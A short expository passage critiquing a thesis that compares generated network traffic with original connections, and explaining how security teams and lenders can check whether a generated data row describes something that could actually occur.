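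The generated traffic is close to the original but not identical. Flood compared eight measures of packet counts and sizes between about 4,000 original connections and 4,000 generated ones, and a statistical test found no significant difference. The durations of the connections differed visibly. The thesis treats one of the test results as proof that the distributions are identical, but a test of this kind can't prove that. A separate test would also be needed to show that traffic matching the row still overloads a server.

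A security team can check whether a row is possible by building the file or traffic it describes and running it. A lender can't do this with an applicant, but it can search its records for someone close to the row or ask an experienced loan officer whether they have seen such a person. A match from either source shows that the row is possible, but a row without a match may still be possible because a future applicant could fit it.
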